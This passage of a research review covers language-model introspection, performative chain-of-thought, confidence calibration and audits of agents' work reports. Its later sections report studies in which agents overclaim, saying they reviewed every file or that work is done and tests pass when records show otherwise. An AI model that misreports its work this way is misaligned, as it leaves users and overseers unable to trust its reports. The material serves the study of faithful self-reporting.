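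In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues studied how models notice injections, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They found "gate" features that push the model towards "No" by default. An injection activates some of a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the rate of noticing fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming relies mostly on later layers, and its accuracy fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, when the researchers made the model name something whether or not it had noticed anything.

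Models can't detect injections after only their initial training on text. At that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Nobody trained these models to detect injections, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

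Training may also teach models to deny what they could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, the model detected 63.8% of injections at one strength, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of the same suppression in models that answered "no" after an injection, because activity in the middle layers still favoured "yes" far more than in trials without one. A model's denial that anything is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing internally.

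These results suggest that if a model's summary of its work mentions that something odd happened, that could be worth following up, even if its explanation of the cause is a guess. This is an extrapolation, because models never encounter injected directions in normal use, and a flawed argument or a misread file may not disturb their internal activity in a similar way.

### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

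A self-summary usually tells a story in order: the model considered the options, ruled some out and reached a conclusion. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether the conclusion really comes last. They took multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had answered, and tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its chain of thought. They did this in three ways:

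- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to stop reasoning and answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and could say that it didn't yet indicate an answer.

If the probe succeeds long before the monitor does, the activations contain an answer that is not yet in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's during the reasoning. Suppose the monitor's accuracy rises steadily from 25% to 95%, while the probe's rises steadily from 75% to 95%. The gap between the two increases is then 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A gap near zero means that the answer becomes detectable in the text and in the activations at about the same pace.

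| Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, mostly recall of facts | 0.417 | 0.435 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard graduate-level science | 0.012 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often detect both models' answers in their activations almost from the start. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On the hard science questions, it saved 30%, and R1's answer emerged in its text at almost exactly the same rate as in its activations.

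A summary of R1's reasoning on an easy question could therefore condense the chain of thought perfectly and still be misleading, because it would describe the model as working out an answer it had from the start. Summaries would be much closer to the truth on hard questions, which are the ones people mostly want explained, but a reader can't always tell which questions a model finds easy. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also tended to have their answers earlier, so the problem may grow as models improve.

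"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still work through the problem to check it, and a model could be doing the same. The probe can show which answer is ahead, but not that the rest of the text is only for display. Some of the text clearly isn't, because the models backtracked or changed their minds almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point, so a summary that mentions a change of mind is probably right that one occurred, but may put it in the wrong place.

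Simple probes that read one token at a time did hardly better than chance, and only probes that combined information from the whole text so far worked. If the researchers had tried only the simple probes, they might have concluded that the model's internal activity didn't contain the answer, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

### The part of a model's activity that it can put into words

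Some of a model's internal activity may be in a form that it can report, while the rest is not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the two in Anthropic's own models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, their method scores words like this:

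word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the model's final layer, for the current token and later ones, measured over 1,000 prompts. W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally ready to produce, rather than those it is producing in one conversation. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the set of patterns that a few of the lens's directions can form.

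In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the reply, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". They then split fuller representations of such concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore contributes very little to what it says when asked.

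Their most important experiment for self-reports used passages in Spanish and other languages. With a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
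| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether it switches language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The model wrote in Spanish while identifying the language as French. It used separate internal processes to write the passage and to name its language. The pattern held across eight passages.

In a similar experiment, the model continued texts with fixed line lengths and broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Changing those numbers changed its answer, but a similar swap did not move its line breaks.

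These experiments show how a model's report could be false without its behaviour revealing the error, since the report and the behaviour can depend on different copies of the same information. They don't show that the model's reports are usually false, because without the swaps it nearly always reported the language and line length correctly. The experiments may also help explain the addition example, if the model's method for finding the last digit lies outside what it can report, but nobody has shown that it does.

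The results are more encouraging for reasoning that has distinct steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model internally represented "spider" before answering 8. Replacing that representation with "ant" changed the answer to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps redirected the answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the answer directly, but 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the lens in that order. The model could put steps like these into words, so a report of them has a chance of being faithful. It has much less information in this form about how it chose its phrasing or formatting.

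The timing of a question may also matter. The word "past" appeared in the lens only when a question about when the events took place came before the story, although the model continued the past-tense story correctly either way. An agent might therefore give a better account of its work if its instructions say at the start what it will have to report. This idea needs testing on long tasks, because these questions concerned short passages.

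Writing steps down also reduces a model's need to hold them internally. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on maths problems when it had to answer directly than when it could write out a chain of thought. This is another reason an agent's summary of long work may depend mainly on the text it can still reread.

The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it can miss a plan or an idea that takes several words to express. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words often failed, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens represents them badly. Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own models. Outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude because they don't have its activations, but they can apply the method to open models.

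### From single concepts to long tasks

To explain an hour of work, a model has to identify which of many steps mattered and how they led to one another, which is much harder than noticing one injected concept that researchers chose. Success at one kind of self-report also may not carry over to another. Opus 4.1 noticed injections most easily at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, but its check on whether it had meant to write a word depended on an earlier layer. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

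Training can improve performance on the narrow task of naming injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with only 7 billion parameters that learned to do this, including for concepts not used in its training. But a model trained this way still may not be able to explain why it carried out a calculation in a particular way.

Researchers could test a model's explanations more closely by making a known change to its internal activity and then asking it to explain its answer. For example, they could swap "Texas" for "California" inside the model, let it answer "Sacramento", and ask how it got there. If it said that it had taken Dallas to be in California, its report would match the step that produced the answer. If it gave some other plausible reason, it would be doing what the model did with "bread". This test would be harder to run on an agent's long task,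 because researchers would first have to find which of thousands of internal steps to swap, and a circuit map covers only one short prompt at a time.

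## Comparing stated confidence with results

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence on tasks of any length by comparing the percentages it gave with the results, over enough tasks that chance has little effect. They don't need to measure the model's internal activity.

### Three ways to score confidence

In the formulas below, N is the number of tasks, p is the model's stated confidence in a task, and c is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

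Expected calibration error (ECE) puts tasks with similar stated confidence into groups, such as 70% to 80%, and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

ECE = sum over groups of (tasks in group ÷ N) × |success rate − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p − c)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

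AUROC = P(p of success > p of failure) + ½ × P(p of success = p of failure)

A perfect AUROC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves four:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on three solved tasks and one failed task, 10% on the other six | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

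For the model that always states 80%, the ECE is |0.4 − 0.8| and the Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) ÷ 10. Always stating 40% gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help a user decide which results to check. The model in the last row has a worse ECE but is much more useful, because its six low-confidence tasks include five of the six failures.

### Coding agents that expect to succeed

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026). Kaddour and colleagues asked whether this extends to agents, whose success depends on a long series of edits and commands.

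The study used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. Three models wrote the solutions, called patches. For each patch, agents built on the model that wrote it estimated the probability of success before the work, at three points during it, and after it. The agents could not run the tests. In a variant of the final estimate, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs first.

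| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

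Every average estimate is far too high. A user who ignored the agents and always predicted each model's true success rate would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models. The agents' ordinary estimates after the work had scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, and looking for bugs lowered these only to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that estimated 80% for every task would produce figures of 100% and 0%. The AUROC values are more informative, and they show that estimates made after the work hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones.

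Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Looking for bugs helped in some cases. One patch added a field to a list of data to fetch, and an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer instructed to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks (11 and 12 points), so it reduced the model's confidence without making it better at telling successful patches from failed ones. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failed tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the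 cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

During the work, the agent's confidence mostly fell whether or not it was going to succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. At some of these checkpoints the ECE was only 0.19, lower than for any estimate made before or after the work. But the AUROC there was 0.52 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT. This is the "always 40%" problem in a real experiment, because the average estimate had moved closer to the true success rate while individual estimates barely distinguished successes from failures.

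For all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary estimates made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It then gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC difference is not statistically significant for any single model.

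The models that reviewed the work afterwards saw the finished patch but not the steps that led to it. Their results therefore measure how well a model judges work by a copy of itself. An agent that remembers its own failed attempts might judge better, but agents asked during the work could see the steps so far and still gave weak estimates, so there is little reason to expect a large improvement.

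### Hard questions, easy questions and reasoning models

SWE-bench Pro is difficult, and difficulty strongly affects how overconfident a model appears. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with six ordinary chat models, all from 2024 or 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were *under*confident.

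Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high when questions are hard and too low when they are easy. The 9-point average gap therefore depends on which questions the researchers chose. Similarly, Kaddour and colleagues' agents might look much less overconfident on routine programming tasks.

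Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

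| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated, although their guesses were barely more accurate. The comparison doesn't prove that training to reason caused the better calibration, because the chat group includes older and smaller models. Writing out some reasoning isn't enough for good calibration, since the prompt asked the chat models to do that too. LifeEval is also an unusually easy test of calibration. The models may have seen the life tables in training, and each question indicates how difficult it is, whereas a programmer who delegates a task gets no such indication.

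### Confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence twice, once before they tried to solve a problem and once after they had answered it. The problems covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. These are the results for the two commercial models:

| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
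|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Confidence estimates were usually somewhat better after answering than before. Claude improved most clearly in mathematics, where its estimates beforehand were no better than chance. But in logic, it became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of the total, the ECE values can't be read as typical error rates for these subjects.

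Kaddour and colleagues saw a weak trend in the opposite direction, possibly because the tasks were different. Working through a maths problem can reveal an error in a step, while a code patch can look correct and still fail a test that nobody has run.

Kale also trained probes on five open models to predict from their internal activity whether an answer was right. The probes beat the models' stated confidence in all three subjects. On logic questions, once the model had answered, they lowered the ECE by 0.18 and raised the AUROC by 0.15. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 0.06 and 0.07. Part of the ECE gain is unsurprising, because the probes had learned from hundreds of graded answers, feedback the models had not received, and a probe could lower the ECE just by learning how often the model is right. The better AUROC is stronger evidence that models contain information about their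 own errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Asking a model for a number may contribute to its overconfidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in one of three boxes but not in the white one. The model then had to say whether the pencil was in the blue box, which the story leaves open. In such cases, it expressed unjustified certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words ("is" rather than "might be"), 27% when it had the option of replying "I don't know", and 80% when it answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

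The researchers then found 20 internal features that push the model towards expressing doubt. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words, but only 1 of 241 given as scores. The researchers tested one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Still, a user who gets "5 out of 5" might learn more by asking the model to describe what the evidence leaves open.

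### Training a model to state better probabilities

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's stated confidence less informative. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, meaning its confidence no longer indicated which answers were wrong.

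An obvious remedy is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the model does best by stating p = q. It could also avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, so the reward must also include points for correct answers.

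CALIBER trains the model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons, and uses a different target for each. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target before reasoning is 75% for all eight, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. The target after reasoning is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the two wrong ones.

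| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Correct answers only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Best method with a single confidence estimate | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 |

Accuracy was lower than with training on correct answers only, by 0.9 points for this model and 1.6 points for a larger one with 30 billion parameters. On the larger model, CALIBER's advantage in ECE almost disappeared (0.022 against 0.023 for the best competing method). But that method had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with CALIBER's 0.797, so it had learned little more than its average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same maths problems they report results on, which probably makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

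The improvement was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that both models answered correctly only about 5% of the time, CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one. To test the choice of targets, Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on the maths problems (an ECE of 0.024) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529). Good calibration on the kind of problem used in training therefore did not reliably predict good calibration on other kinds.

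Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified a reason such rewards achieve less than they should. The reasoning models they tested stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the responses it produces, so if a model almost never states 30% confidence, training can rarely reinforce that response, even where it would earn a higher reward. After ordinary confidence training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower, a pattern that resembles the hard-easy effect.

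Their method, CalibSFT, adds a stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that particular answer:

target = 0.5 × success rate + 0.5 × c

If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, each right answer gets a confidence target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3, so the average target across the 50 attempts equals the success rate of 0.6. The researchers then select an equal number of answers for each target value, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. It learns the reasoning only from correct answers but learns to state its confidence from both correct and incorrect ones.

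This extra stage improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. For one of them, the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. The stage requires 50 answers per question and depends on the later training. Without that training, CalibSFT lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's stated confidence was more reasonable on average, but the model was worse at picking out its mistakes.

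A single confidence percentage at the end of a long piece of reasoning also can't show which part is weak. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning became doubtful. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. A marker shows the user where to start checking, though about two in five wrong answers still had none.

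### Confidence in a general lesson

All of these experiments score confidence in one answer or one patch. None of them measures whether a model's confidence is justified when it draws a lesson from cases it has solved. Michael and colleagues leave it to future research to study even a model's confidence in its total score on a test.

A lesson is harder to score because someone must first decide what it covers. Suppose an agent is 70% confident that website owners should "always start with the slowest query", and the advice helps on 80 of 100 other websites. The lesson is false if it means every website but true if it means most websites, so the same 70% counts towards overconfidence on the first reading and underconfidence on the second.

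The measured success rate also depends on the mix of test cases. If the advice helps on 80% of small websites and 20% of large ones, it will work 74% of the time in a test where nine in ten websites are small (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), but only 50% of the time in an even mix. An agent that predicted 74% would look perfectly calibrated in the first test and badly overconfident in the second. The researcher therefore has to decide which cases the test will cover, and in what proportions, and tell the agent before it states its confidence.

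Checking calibration also requires many lessons. Testing "this works on most websites" on 100 websites shows whether that claim is true, but gives only one result for judging the agent's confidence. Testing a hundred such lessons on 50 cases each would take 5,000 runs. Asking the agent to predict a rate, such as the share of websites on which the advice will help, takes fewer runs because each lesson then gives a measured rate to compare with the prediction.

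LifeEval comes close to this. The claim that a man who has reached 80 will die within 20 years of a given age is in effect about a whole population, and its scope is fixed by age, sex and the permitted error. The reasoning models' confidence followed the true rates closely, which suggests that models can judge how often a general claim holds when its scope is explicit. But those models drew on what they had learned about lifespans in training, whereas an agent that has just sped up one website has much less evidence for a general lesson.

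Models may also need a separate prompt to notice when a lesson doesn't state its scope. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give one rating for their confidence in an action and another for whether the user's request was complete. "Find me a shirt", for example, lacks a size and colour even if the agent is good at shopping. On simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, agents that gave two ratings were better at deciding when to ask for clarification. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and unnecessary questions, were 73% higher than with a single confidence rating. A model could similarly give separate ratings for whether a lesson is true and whether its scope is clear, though Matsnev did not test lessons.

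Calibration may be poor when a lesson extends to unfamiliar cases. Kale trained predictors of a model's success that carried over from one set of factual questions to another, but not reliably from facts to mathematics. CALIBER's calibration also became much worse on SimpleQA. Confidence that was reliable on one type of task is therefore weak support for a lesson about another.

The *PotARCin* grid puzzles could directly test a model's stated confidence with little extra work. *PotARCin* already runs each model's program on further grids, so the set of grids is fixed and the scoring is automatic. Researchers would only have to ask the model beforehand what share of those grids its program will get right.

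## Checking agents' final reports against the record of their actions

A confidence score covers a task as a whole, but an agent's final report usually contains several separate statements, some of which may be false even when the task succeeded. Researchers can check many of these statements against the action record. Such an audit has three steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can be true or false on their own.
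2. Find the entries in the action record that bear on each claim.
3. Label each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.

Suppose an agent finishes its work on a slow website and reports: "I rewrote the slowest query. All tests pass. Pages now load in under a second, and the fix is live."

| Claim | Action record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I rewrote the slowest query | The agent timed every query and edited the slowest | Supported |
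| All tests pass | The agent ran 12 of the 40 tests, and those 12 passed | Unsupported |
| Pages load in under a second | One measurement, of the home page: 0.8 seconds | Unsupported |
| The fix is live | The command to publish the fix ended in an error | Contradicted |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The other 28 tests might pass, for example, and pages that an agent reports are fast might be fast even if it never measured them. But if an agent reports running a command and a complete log contains no such command, the report is false.

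### Reviews that skip files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested agents' claims to have read everything they were asked to review. They gave agents five tasks: a security audit, a review of a company's cloud set-up, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for roughly the next two weeks of a software team's work. Each task involved 100 to 519 files, which together fitted within the amount of text each commercial model can take in at once.

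The agents were under no pressure to lie. All the tools worked, the tasks were feasible, and the prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review. An agent that read half the files and said so would have counted as honest.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. When an agent left any file untouched, a judging model sorted its report into one of three classes:

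- An *overclaim* says that the review covered everything.
- An *omission* doesn't say so, but doesn't mention the gap either.
- An *admission* tells the user that the review was partial.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the final reports from those runs, 52.8% were overclaims, 27.5% were omissions and 19.6% were admissions. The table shows six of the twelve models.

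| Model | Runs with untouched files | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A claim-by-claim audit would label that sentence as supported. The researchers noticed the omission only because they had separately measured which files the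 agent read.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the serious defects that the researchers had planted in each set of files, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, so an honest report was not a sign of better work, but the user could tell from it that defects might remain.

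The study probably undercounts false claims about reading, because its standard for touching a file was lenient. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of their lines and reported that it had read all 240 files, and the study did not count this as an overclaim. But the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates describe large, tedious reviews and shouldn't be applied to everything agents do. The judging model is a smaller concern, since it gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the reports.

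More capable models in the same family were no less likely to mislead once they had left a gap. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, in which they either required or prohibited subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work).

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
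| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude from the fourth row that subagents do not improve honesty. The last row, derived from their figures, is more relevant to a user, who doesn't know in advance which reviews are incomplete. The requirement to use subagents reduced the number of misleading reports by a third, because it left fewer gaps to report.

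### False reports that users challenge

Tasks designed by researchers can't show how often agents' false reports trouble people in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on public software projects. GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second check of the evidence left 16,118 episodes, of which 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as announcing success too early.

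That percentage is a share of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640 of them, not a share of the sessions. If each of these episodes occurred in a different session, they would cover 17.7% of the sessions, which is the maximum possible. Neither figure is the rate of false reports, because the search could find only false reports that a developer had noticed and challenged in the conversation.

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes over time, while the overall rate of episodes fell. Suppose an agent's users object 100 times in one month, 20 of them about false reports, and 60 times in a later month, 15 of them about false reports. The share rises from 20% to 25% even though there are fewer false reports. The result suggests that agents are improving more slowly at reporting than at other things, but not that their reports are getting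 worse.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what such false reports contain. From 1,221 of these annotations, the researchers kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unfounded. They compared the claims with the action records and sorted 339 of them into four categories and eleven subtypes.

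| Category | Subtypes, with number of claims | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Unfinished work called complete (110); a promised case that the code doesn't handle (71); one successful step taken as proof that everything works (56) | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | Results of checks (21); actions taken (13); quantities (11) | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | Causes stated without proof (25); false rules about how software behaves (17) | 42 | 12.4% |
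| Misattributed evidence | Wrong feature or component (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category. The third category resembles the false physical explanations in the photon study.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the version awaiting review was unchanged. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have stated that the test with the stand-in passed and that startup in the real program still needed checking.

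Correcting a false report took users an average of 4.3 further messages. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, but was less than six minutes in half of the cases.

### Why admissions cannot give a rate

A sample of admitted errors contains only reports with errors, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often reports contain them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reports contain a false claim, users notice 60 of these, and the agent admits 50, so that the sample holds 50 reports. To work out the total of 300, researchers would need to know how often users notice false claims and how often agents admit them, and neither rate can be calculated from the sample.

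The selection also distorts the mix of errors. If an agent says a broken feature is finished, the user will notice as soon as they try it, whereas a wrong explanation of why an earlier version failed may never cause any trouble. Overstated success might therefore make up less than 69.3% of all false claims, and faulty explanations more than 12.4%.

An admission is also a self-report, and the agent makes it just after a user has objected. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", so an agent might confess to an error it didn't make. Yang and colleagues therefore did not rely on admissions alone, and they set aside 56 (14%) of the 395 admitted claims they collected because they could not determine from the records what state the work had been in. Those admissions may have been correct, but the main evidence for them was the agent's own statement.

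### Reports that nobody had challenged

To estimate how common false claims are, the same researchers sampled sessions at random and audited one report from each, whether or not a user had objected. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 contained two or more.

One researcher labelled each report and another checked the labels. The developers in this sample had chosen to publish their logs and may not be typical. Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a result for these reports, not an estimate for all sessions. The figure also depends on how much an agent writes, since a report with ten claims has more chances to fail than a report with two. Their later results imply that about one in five of the individual claims was false or unsupported.

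They then built an automatic auditor, FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the action record up to that point, and instructions based on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and record and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both methods covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
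| Unfaithful claims that it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines the first two rows into a single score:

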